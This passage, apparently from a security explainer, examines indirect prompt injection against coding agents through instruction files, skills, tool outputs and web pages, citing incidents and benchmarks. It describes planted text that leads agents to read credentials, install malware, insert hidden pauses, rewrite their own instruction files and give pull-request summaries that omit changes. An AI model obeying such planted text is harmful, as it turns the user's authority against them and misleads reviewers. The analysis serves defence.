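# Indirect prompt injection through AGENTS.md files, skills, tool outputs and web pages: requests for credentials, workspace escape, and how to test for them

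## How a coding agent takes in text, and why that text can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a file in a shared project, rather than sending it to the model directly. The model may then carry it out as if the user had asked for it. Coding agents are attractive targets because they read a lot of text written by strangers and act on real computers, often from an account that holds passwords and keys.

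A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file or running a command, receives the result and chooses again. The harness is the program around the model that assembles its input text, runs the actions and enforces permissions. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model. OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code is Codex CLI. The context is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action, and it is the model's only source of information about the task at hand.

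### One turn of the agent loop

The harness first assembles the context from several pieces, which Bolin (2026) lists for Codex CLI in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. Each piece has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest priority to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. A system message, the tool definitions and the model's base instructions come first. A developer message follows, describing the sandbox (which limits the files and network that the agent's shell commands can reach) and when to ask the user's permission. The harness then adds a user-role message with standing instructions from several sources, another with the working directory and shell type, and finally the user's typed request.

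The model either writes a final message, which ends the loop, or proposes a tool call. A tool call names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the shell tool and a command that prints a file. Nothing happens on the computer unless the harness allows the call and runs it. The harness then appends the output to the context and queries the model again.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a request to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the test suite, and the harness returns three failures. In the second, the model reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and in the fourth it only writes a reply. A turn here is one round trip between the model and its tools. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's request to the final answer, so turn counts from the two companies are not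 comparable.

Bolin points out that Codex keeps the old context as an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. Text that entered on the third turn is therefore still there on the thirtieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the harness has condensed it. This matters for security because a model that does not act on a planted instruction at first will still have it in its context each time it chooses a later action.

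### Four channels, and who can write to them

A channel is a route by which outside text enters the context. The four channels here differ in who can write to them, when their text loads and how much authority the harness gives it.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When it enters the context | Authority the harness gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | The user, and anyone whose changes reach the repository | At the start of a session | High: standing guidance for the project |
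| Skills | The skill's author, and anyone who can change its folder | A short description at the start, the full text when a task matches | High once loaded: directions for doing the task |
| Tool outputs | Whoever wrote the file, log, issue comment or program behind the output | On demand, when a tool call returns | Low: material to work with |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or edit a page the agent opens | On demand, through a search or fetch tool | Low: the same as other tool results |

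A project instruction file holds conventions the agent should know, such as how to run the tests. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md in every session and can read AGENTS.md instead, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. According to Daniel Vaughan's personal blog post *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026), Codex loads AGENTS.md files first from the user's own configuration folder, then from the top of the repository down to the current directory, each in its own user-role message. This fits Bolin's account of the standing instructions, but a blog is weak evidence for the details. If Vaughan is right, the model receives the user's own AGENTS.md file, one that an unknown contributor added to the repository, and the user's typed request all under the same user role.

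Skills are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, for a recurring kind of job. Claude Code at first shows the model only each skill's description. It loads the full text when the model uses the skill, so that text can go unread for weeks.

Tool outputs are the broadest channel. They include command output, logs, issue comments, and any README or source file the agent opens. In Bolin's example, the user asks for a diagram in the README, the model proposes a command that prints the file, and the contents come back as the command's output. The harness treats them as it would treat a compiler error. According to Vaughan, Codex gives tool outputs the lowest priority. Web pages also arrive as tool outputs, through search and fetch, but they deserve separate treatment because people can write them without any access to the project.

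Security engineers also sort text by where it came from. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. It treats everything from the repository or command output as untrusted, including AGENTS.md and skills stored in the project. This classification doesn't match the authority column of the table, because a project instruction file can come from a stranger and still enter the context as guidance.

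In their experiment, they put the same request for an unneeded but harmless action in five different places in small Python projects, then had a team of agents repair a bug. When the whole team shared one set of permissions fitted to the task, the action was carried out in 11 of 15 runs with the request in AGENTS.md, 7 of 15 each for a README and a skill, and 4 of 15 each for a source comment and test output. This is the order we would expect if the channel's authority matters. But 15 runs per placement is few, all of them used one model (qwen3.5-flash), and moving the request also changed which agent saw it first, so authority may explain only part of the difference.

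### The definition and its origin

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone other than the user or the agent's developer has placed in content the agent reads. If the user asks for four-space indentation in an AGENTS.md file, that instruction is not an injection, because it comes from the user and the agent is meant to follow it.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and at first the attacker was usually the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the indirect form, in which an attacker reaches the model by writing to sources that an application is likely to retrieve on the user's behalf. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant and on code-completion engines, and listed web pages, e-mails, documents and imported code among the routes. It also catalogued possible harms,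 from data theft to text that copies itself from one application to the next. It compared processing untrusted text with running untrusted code, and that comparison has held up well for models that can call tools.

### Why the model has no fixed boundary between data and instruction

Programmers solved a similar problem with databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name. If the program pastes the name straight into a database command, a visitor can type a "name" that contains another command, and the database will run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately. The database identifies the command before it handles the name, so it treats any SQL in the name as ordinary text.

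The server converts the whole context into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model predicts the next token from all those before it. Unlike a parameterised database query, the context has no separate slot that keeps data from being treated as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues from this that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one parameterised queries gave databases.

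Roles only partly solve this problem. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains how the company wants its models to behave, describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level and the levels settle conflicts. But the model has to apply that ranking itself, through the same prediction it uses for everything else. Good training makes a model less likely to mistake data for a command, but can't rule out the mistake the way a database engine does for parameters. David C describes such training, along with methods of marking which text is data, as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one.

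Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on long command-line tasks, with instructions injected into files, terminal output and similar places. The attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent carried out the injected instruction, averaged 19.6% as judged by another model. It varied widely by model, from 3.2% for the most resistant to 41.9% for the least.

The problem is harder for coding agents because they are supposed to act on data they read. An agent should install a package when an error message shows that it is missing, and follow the build steps in a README. A rule like "never act on anything you read in a file" would make the agent useless, and a planted request can look just like ordinary maintenance. Bouras and colleagues describe a tampered test whose output includes an instruction to replace a signing key in a normal source file. The request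 doesn't look dangerous, and an agent in the middle of a repair has no sure way to distinguish it from a real message.

### The confused deputy and ambient authority

The damage depends on what the agent is able to do, and the theory behind this long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file for debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

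Every part had worked as its programmers intended. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using. A deputy here is a program that manages authority from more than one source, and a confused deputy is one that someone has manipulated into misusing that authority.

Ambient authority made the accident possible. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and gives Unix file permissions as an example. A program opens a file by giving its name, without presenting a credential for that file, and the system checks whether the account is allowed to open it.

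Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs under the developer's account, which can also read the private SSH keys in the home folder that let the developer log in to other machines. When the agent runs the test, the output contains a planted instruction to open one of those keys. Fixing the test requires nothing outside the project, but if the model proposes to read the key, the operating system allows it because the developer's account has permission to read that file. Anthropic says that Claude Code can run any command the user could, subject to any permission settings in place.

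The agent is in the compiler's position here, because it has the user's authority but somebody else chooses the file. Hardy's remedy does not carry over to agents, however. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it, so that the compiler would write debugging output using only the access the user had given it. An agent's confusion arises inside the model when it chooses its next action, and nobody can rewrite that step as a rule. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

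### Reading, attempting and effect

Three things must happen before a planted instruction can do harm, and each can happen without the next. First, the text enters the model's context. Second, the model tries to obey it, in practice by proposing a tool call that serves the instruction. Third, the harness runs the call, and the call has an effect, such as creating a file or sending data off the machine.

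Bouras and colleagues recorded the second and third events separately. They built CapScope, an addition to the harness that sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before any agent reads the repository. Each helper agent gets its own permissions within that limit when the lead agent hands it a piece of the work, and the harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it. In 75 runs with CapScope, the model proposed the injected action in 34, and the action took effect in 3, compared with 47 of 75 runs with no restrictions beyond those of the account. The harness refused the action in the other 31 runs where the model proposed it, so someone who looked only at effects might wrongly credit the model with resisting in those runs. The model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, and in 27 of the 34 runs it made further attempts.

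In some of the remaining 41 runs, the model may have read the instruction and ignored it, and in others it may never have come across it. Counting proposals does not distinguish these cases, and only the first is evidence of resistance. Reading the instruction is not in itself a failure. Nguyen and colleagues count a run as compromised only if the injected text influences what the agent does or decides, not if the model merely notices, quotes or reasons about it. For example, an agent that warns its user about a suspicious comment has read the comment but has not tried to follow it.

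Running a test suite executes the project's own code, so hostile code in a test file can read or change data directly, even if the model isn't misled. An unexpected file on disk therefore doesn't show that an injection worked unless the record of tool calls connects that file to something the model proposed.

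## Instructions in project files: AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

A project instruction file saves developers from explaining the project to an agent in every session. Anthropic suggests adding a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when a new teammate would need the same information. It recommends limiting the file to build commands, conventions and standing rules, and keeping it under 200 lines. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives similar examples for Codex, such as asking for confirmation before adding a new production dependency. Teams usually keep the file in the repository, so everyone who copies the project gets it.

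Competing products now share the AGENTS.md convention. GitHub's Copilot coding agent has read AGENTS.md since August 2025, along with CLAUDE.md and Google's equivalent, GEMINI.md, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). A single tampered file can therefore reach several agents.

### How agents find the files

Codex collects its instructions once, when a run starts. OpenAI confirms the search order that Vaughan described. Codex starts with the user's own configuration folder, then goes from the project root (usually the top folder of the Git repository) down to the working directory, where the user started Codex. It doesn't search folders below that. It takes at most one file from each folder. A file named AGENTS.override.md replaces AGENTS.md in the same folder, and the user can add other file names to the search. Codex joins the files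 in the order it finds them and stops adding more once they total 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit.

Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md in the working directory and in every folder above it, up to the root of the file system, so it can load files from outside the repository. It loads a CLAUDE.md file from a folder below the working directory only when the model first reads or edits another file in that folder. An instruction file can therefore enter the context partway through a task without the user or the model choosing to open it. A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files by path, and those can import more, up to four steps deep.

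Text from the project's main CLAUDE.md is also more likely than most other text to remain in the context during a long conversation. When Claude Code condenses the conversation, it rereads that file from disk and puts it back into the context.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. A CLAUDE.local.md file, which holds a user's private notes on a project, also stops Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md, but the user's general file in the home folder does not. In interactive sessions, Claude Code prints a line naming the AGENTS.md file it has loaded. Anthropic added AGENTS.md support on September 18, 2026, and extended it on September 23 to sessions through Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and similar services. Many guides still say that Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md. *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md* (Galstian, 2026) said so on September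 8, which was correct at the time.

The user can change this default, but Claude Code ignores the setting in the project's own settings files, so a repository can't use them to turn on its own AGENTS.md. Still, many repositories began supplying guidance to Claude Code in September without anyone changing a file in them. A security test run before September 18 that planted an instruction only in AGENTS.md did not test whether Claude Code follows project instructions, because Claude Code did not load that file as instructions.

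The table summarises other agents' rules. The entries for Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Cascade, the agent in the Windsurf editor, come from Galstian. Gemini CLI and Aider, two more command-line agents, read AGENTS.md only if the user points them to it, according to the personal blog KernelTalks.

| Agent | Project files it reads | Files in nested folders | When several files apply |
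|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | AGENTS.md, or an override or fallback name | From the project root down to the working directory | Codex joins them, with the most specific last |
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md | From the working directory upwards at the start, and below it on demand | Claude Code joins them, with the most specific last |
| Copilot coding agent | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and GitHub's own formats | Yes | Nested AGENTS.md files apply to their part of the project |
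| Zed | The first match on an ordered list of names | No | Only the first match applies |
| Cascade | AGENTS.md | Yes | Nested files become rules for their folder |

### Which file wins

The harness determines which files reach the model, but if two of them conflict, the model has to choose between them. According to OpenAI's *Customization*, files closer to the working directory take precedence. OpenAI explains that this is only because their text comes later in the context. Nothing guarantees that the model will follow the later text. Anthropic says that if a user's rule and a project's rule conflict, Claude may follow either one. Codex's override file is more reliable because it keeps the other file in its folder out of the context.

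Precedence rules often don't protect against a planted instruction, because they only matter when instructions conflict. For example, if the user's file sets the indentation style and the team's file describes how to run the tests, a planted instruction to do something unrelated contradicts neither.

### Why a harness can't just ignore these files

Agents are supposed to follow project instruction files. If an agent treated AGENTS.md as data, like a log file, the developer would have to retype the same guidance in every session. A harness can offer an option to skip the files, and Claude Code has a setting that limits it to the instructions an organisation manages centrally. But skipping project files removes their benefit along with the risk.

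Nor can a harness easily sort good files from bad by their content, since a planted request can pass for ordinary maintenance here too. Google Cloud warns that such files can influence which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts, without containing any exploit code. (Settings files that start programs when someone opens a folder are a separate danger, since they don't depend on misleading a model.)

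It may work better to check where the text came from. Claude Code already does this when a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working directory, by asking the user for approval the first time. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. Outside its Cowork sessions, Claude Code loads the imports in a user's own CLAUDE.md without asking. But knowing the source isn't enough to decide how to handle a change to the project's CLAUDE.md itself, because teammates normally change that file through commits.

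Anthropic and OpenAI both tell developers not to rely on these files for enforcement. Anthropic calls them "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends permission settings or hooks, which are commands the harness runs at fixed points whatever the model decides. OpenAI advises pairing AGENTS.md with tools that check its rules. A line in CLAUDE.md that forbids reading passwords is therefore only a request to the model, as is a planted line that asks it to read them.

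### A dependency that wrote an AGENTS.md file

In July 2025, NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported to OpenAI that a malicious software library could redirect Codex through AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the test. The team wrote a tiny program that printed a greeting and depended on a library the team had deliberately made malicious. A developer then asked Codex, which was running in an isolated container with internet access off, to change the greeting.

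During the build, the library created an AGENTS.md file in the project. Codex followed that file and inserted a five-minute pause at the start of the program. The code that NVIDIA shows after the run still contains the old greeting, so Codex did not make the change the developer had requested. Codex then opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes, and the summary did not mention the pause. AGENTS.md had also instructed Codex to add text to the code, and that text influenced the model that wrote the summary.

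Nothing in the container stopped the attack. Cutting off the internet did not help because the attack needed no connection, and the altered code left the container through the pull request. A reviewer would have seen the pause in the changed lines but not in the summary.

In NVIDIA's test, the agent acted on the AGENTS.md file within the same task. It isn't clear whether the same sequence would work today. According to OpenAI, Codex now assembles its chain of instructions when a run starts, so an AGENTS.md file that appears during the build would not become standing guidance until the next run. The model could still find the file and open it like any other.

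OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether someone comparing the old and new code would see the change. On August 19, 2025, it concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what was already possible with compromised dependencies and existing inference APIs, which let any program query a model, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but maintains that agents add a new dimension to the old problem.

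OpenAI's reply is mostly right about the container in NVIDIA's test. The library's code was already running there and could have added the pause to the program directly. The agent mainly made the change look more trustworthy by submitting it as the answer to a developer's request, under a misleading summary. Without the agent, the library might also have had no easy way to use a model, because the internet was off and it presumably couldn't have reached an outside inference API.

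The reply is weaker when the agent has more authority than the build. Some teams run builds in a container without credentials, while the agent works outside it with the developer's logins. Malicious code in the build can't use those logins itself, but an agent that trusts a file left by the build might use them for the attacker. In this case the agent does add to the risk, and it is another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

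OpenAI's comparison also assumes that the attacker can already run code, but a contributor may only be able to propose changes to a repository's text files. If a maintainer merges that contributor's tampered AGENTS.md file, the contributor gains influence over an agent that can run commands, which is much more than a change to a text file would normally allow.

NVIDIA recommends pinning exact dependency versions, restricting which files agents can read and write, and watching for unexpected changes to AGENTS.md. Restricting only the agent's file-editing tools would not have stopped this attack, because the library wrote the file. The protection has to cover every process that can write to the project folder.

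Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) describes a small-scale attempt at such monitoring. The scanner stores a fingerprint of each instruction file and inspects any file that is new or has changed. It caught all ten malicious test files and mistakenly flagged 3 of 116 real files. But Workloft wrote both the checks and the test files, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the scanner would catch attacks Workloft did not anticipate. The scanner also treats any files that exist when it first runs as safe.

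### A planted file in a Downloads folder

On October 22, 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for computers that run AI agents, published *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The company reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malware package from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, before any of the package's code ran. It traced the attempt to an instruction planted in an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, which looked like ordinary engineering notes.

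Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's machine. The company suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and can choose its name and contents. Its researchers tested this with a page that delivered the same file to an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions, then downloaded and ran the real malicious package. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. These tests show that a website could have planted the customer's file, but another program on the machine could also have written it. We can't estimate how common such files are from a single customer's machine.

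The attack also depends on where the user starts the agent. If Codex finds no project root, it looks for project instructions only in the current folder, so a file in Downloads applies when the user starts Codex in that folder. Claude Code now also loads an AGENTS.md file from Downloads if there is no CLAUDE.md in that folder or above it.

Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. Elsewhere it says that half of the companies it measured had employees who used these assistants at all. If both statements describe the same companies, nearly every company with such assistants also runs them in Downloads, which seems unlikely. The figures also don't give the share of sessions at risk, because a customer may count if one employee once started an agent in Downloads. The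 company also says that every user of these assistants who uses a browser is exposed, but the attack requires starting an agent in one particular folder. Forever Security has a commercial interest in making the danger look large.

A harness could ask the user for approval before it loads an instruction file that a browser has downloaded, or one in a folder that isn't a code project. As the company notes, operating systems already require approval before running a program from the internet, and Claude Code has a similar step for outside imports. The company therefore seems too pessimistic when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is working as designed. Users can also avoid this route by not starting agents in Downloads.

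### How often agents follow a planted file

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu et al., 2025) reported the best-known figure: poisoned development resources got AI coding editors to run an attacker's commands in up to 84% of attempts. That was the highest rate found, not the average. Products and models have changed a great deal since, so the figure is best read as a measure of how exposed editors were in 2025.

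*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer figures for individual kinds of file. The researchers built a system that automatically generates attacks and the files and web pages needed to try them, then collected 330 of the attacks in a fixed benchmark. The benchmark is mainly for OpenClaw and similar personal assistants, which keep instructions and memories between sessions, but the researchers also ran it on Codex and Claude Code.

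For each kind of file, the benchmark has 30 planting cases and 30 already-planted cases. In the planting cases, the agent's instruction file starts out clean, and during a task the agent reads a web page or document written to make it add the attacker's rule to that file. In the already-planted cases, the rule is in the file from the start, and the benchmark tests whether the agent takes the harmful action during a normal task. Li and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded, so both can be true of the same run.

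The table gives their results for AGENTS.md, or for CLAUDE.md with Claude Code. For comparison, it also includes OpenClaw and SeClaw, a similar assistant designed for security.

| Agent and model | Planting: task completed | Planting: attack succeeded | Already planted: task completed | Already planted: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
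| SeClaw, GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 6.7% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 43.3% | 36.7% | 13.3% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 70.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| SeClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 6.7% | 46.7% | 23.3% |

Codex wrote the attacker's rule into its own AGENTS.md in 23 of 30 cases, and Claude Code wrote it into CLAUDE.md in 13 of 30. This is worrying because the agent will load text from a stranger's web page as guidance in later sessions. People who worry only about who can commit to a repository may overlook that the agent itself can write to the file.

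When the rule was already in place, Codex acted on it in 19 of 30 cases and Claude Code in 4 of 30. Li and colleagues also ran 30 ordinary injections, which were placed in text in the agent's environment and had to work within one session. These succeeded in 7 cases with Codex and 5 with Claude Code. Codex therefore followed instructions in AGENTS.md much more often than instructions in other material, as we would expect if it gives that file more authority. For Claude Code, the two rates were similar. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases involve different tasks and attacks.

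The harness made a large difference even with the same model and cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack from an already-planted file succeeded in 26 of 30 cases in OpenClaw but only 4 of 30 in Claude Code. But Claude Code completed only 11 of the 30 user tasks, while OpenClaw completed 25. Some of Claude Code's apparent resistance may come from stopping work altogether, and the success rates alone don't show whether it stopped because it detected the attack or for an unrelated reason.

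These percentages aren't the odds that an arbitrary attack will work, because Li and colleagues selected the benchmark cases based on success in an earlier trial on OpenClaw with a DeepSeek model. This favours attacks already known to work on at least one agent. With 30 cases per cell, one case moves a result by more than three percentage points. The models are also no longer current. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic made Claude Opus 5.5 the default Opus model in Claude Code.

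### Planted coding advice

An attacker might also use an instruction file to make the agent write vulnerable code. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, three for each of 12 types of security weakness. In this benchmark, an agent fills in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project.

For each type of weakness, they wrote two malicious instruction files that presented leaving out defensive checks as good engineering, one recommending it and the other insisting on it. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and another coding agent, OpenCode, with Qwen 3.8 27B and with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each combination of agent and model did the tasks once with no instruction file, once with the milder file and once with the forceful one.

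The finished code counted as secure if it compiled and an input that had crashed the original, vulnerable version no longer triggered the error. The project's own tests separately checked whether the code worked.

The malicious files changed the share of secure results by between -8 and +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the version of the file. Four of the six changes were improvements. No change was larger than three tasks, and Santos de Moura and colleagues say that a change of fewer than six tasks can't be distinguished from chance.

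Six is a sensible cut-off because it is the smallest number of changed tasks that can give a significant result at the usual 5% level. If the file has no effect, a task whose result changes is equally likely to become secure or insecure. The probability that five changed tasks all change in the same direction is then 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. For six tasks it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

The results for individual tasks show the same pattern. The researchers compared 204 pairs of results, each from the same task with and without a malicious file. In 30 pairs, only one of the two results was secure. It was the one without the file in 15 pairs and the one with the file in the other 15. If the files reliably made code less secure, the result without the file should have been the secure one clearly more often.

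This is good evidence against a large general effect, but not proof that such files are harmless. With 36 tasks, a malicious file could lower one agent's rate of secure code by more than ten percentage points and stay below the six-task cut-off. The researchers ran each task only once under each condition and had no harmless instruction file for comparison. They plan a larger study with at least three runs per condition and a harmless control file.

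The result is compatible with the high success rates in AutoRedClaw because the two studies measured different things. AutoRedClaw counted specific actions, such as deleting a file, that an agent would rarely take unless told to. Models often write insecure code even without an attacker, so the effect of bad advice is harder to detect. Santos de Moura and colleagues did not test whether agents would run harmful commands or reveal credentials, and they used a newer Claude model than AutoRedClaw did.

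### What the agent tells the developer

Santos de Moura and colleagues also checked whether the agents mentioned the instruction file. Claude Code named it in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it explained that it had added no extra checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md, and warned that a malformed input could still cause an error. The code was insecure, but a developer who read the message would have known about the weakness and its source.

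With both models, OpenCode rarely mentioned the file in its final messages but mentioned it much more often in its reasoning, the working notes a model produces before it answers. In 18 sessions, the reasoning described the file as an attack. DeepSeek's reasoning did so in a third of its sessions with the forceful version of the file and in none with the milder version.

Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In one session, DeepSeek called the file adversarial and decided to ignore it, but still wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file. Compared with the results without the file, the code was less secure in three of the 18 sessions and more secure in two. Such small numbers could easily be due to chance. They may also mean that a model can reject bad advice and still make the same mistake by itself.

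The researchers recommend that agents name every instruction file that shaped a change and report any suspicions about the file. They advise developers to review these files as carefully as code and to run security tests on what agents write. Testers should also collect the agent's reasoning where the product makes it available, because in 14 of the 18 sessions where the reasoning described the file as an attack, the final message did not mention the file.

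## Instructions in skills

Developers can reuse a skill in any project, for example to review code or extract tables from PDF files. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard two months later. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have adopted the format, including Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Developers often get skills from strangers, through public marketplaces or by copying folders from other people's repositories.

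### What a skill contains and when it loads

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. This file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts and reference files, such as documentation or sample data. Li, Wu and colleagues give the example of a skill for PDF files. Its description recommends the skill whenever the user mentions a PDF, and its instructions direct the agent to a text-extraction script in the same folder.

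Harnesses load these parts in stages so a user can install many skills without filling the context. A skill's author can influence the agent in a different way at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What the author can influence |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | The name and description of each available skill enter the context | Which tasks the model chooses the skill for |
| The model chooses the skill | The rest of SKILL.md enters the context | How the model does the task, including which files it opens and which commands it proposes |
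| The model opens a reference file | That file's text enters the context | The same as for SKILL.md |
| The model calls a script | The script runs, and its output enters the context | Anything the script has permission to do, and the output the model reads next |

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if a skill's description is too broad, the model will load the skill for tasks that nobody considered when reviewing it. Any permissions that come with the skill then apply to those tasks too. The model reads the body of SKILL.md only after choosing the skill, so an instruction there has no effect on a test run in which the model never chooses it.

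A script is ordinary code, so once the model decides to call it, the script can do harm without misleading the model any further. In Claude Code, a SKILL.md file can also contain inline shell commands, which the harness runs while it loads the skill, without the model calling them. According to the handbook, a setting replaces these commands with a placeholder, except in skills that come with Claude Code or that an organisation manages centrally. A skill can also list tools that it may use without asking the user.

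Li, Wu and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024. A plugin ran on its provider's servers, could perform only the operations listed in its manifest, and had to pass a review before publication. A skill can run on the user's machine, and a single approval covers everything it does later. The standard lets authors declare what a skill needs, but doesn't require harnesses to enforce the declaration. A harness can still sandbox the skill, but the user has no reliable list of the skill's needs to check the sandbox against.

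How much damage a skill can do depends on where it runs. Li, Wu and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but can run with all of the user's permissions in Claude Code, which now offers isolation as an option.

### Hostile skills, and honest skills that read hostile text

In the simpler case, the skill itself is malicious. This still counts as indirect prompt injection, even though the user chose to install the skill and the agent is supposed to follow it, because the user agreed only to what the skill was supposed to do. Someone who installs a skill for help with PDFs has not agreed to hand over their SSH keys. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between what users approve and what skills do the "consent gap".

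Criminals already use hostile skills on a large scale. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered research by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though there were probably fewer victims, because one person or build system can download a skill many times. Li, Wu and colleagues describe what seems to be the same campaign, which ran throughout July and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' machines and automated build systems.

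Malicious skills usually combine prompt injection with malicious code. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand for the security company Snyk (*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*). All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. The researchers think the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would reject. A scanner that inspects only code will miss the prompt injection.

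In the other case, the author means no harm, but the skill tells the agent to read something that other people can write, such as a web page or a social media feed. An attacker can then plant an instruction there without touching the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub, a large public marketplace, fetch untrusted content, as do 9 of the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, another marketplace. Many of these skills need this content to work, such as those that summarise news.

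Some skills download their own instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one for Moltbook, a website for AI agents, that runs every few hours, checks for a new version and replaces its own files. Whoever controls the website can change what every user's agent does without anyone reviewing the new text first. Even if the operator is honest, an attacker who took over the server could do the same.

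It can be impossible to tell the two cases apart by reading the skill. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to an outside web page, and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. AIR then changed the page. The new text only had agents collect their users' e-mail addresses, and AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, says it reached about 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the pull request, the review and the skill file on GitHub, which provides outside evidence of how the skill was accepted, but not of how many agents it reached.

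A marketplace can delete a malicious skill. Deleting a legitimate skill because it fetches a poisoned page would remove something useful, and the page could still reach agents through other skills or an ordinary search. Instead, the harness has to treat whatever the skill fetches as untrusted and limit what the agent can do after reading it.

### What the skill surveys counted

Researchers have scanned thousands of skills, and their headline figures range from well under 1% to more than half, mostly because they counted different things.

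In the best-known survey, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short files, skills not in English and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. Two automatic tools then searched the instructions and scripts for 14 risky patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each skill that either tool flagged. They found at least one risky pattern in 26.1% of the skills.

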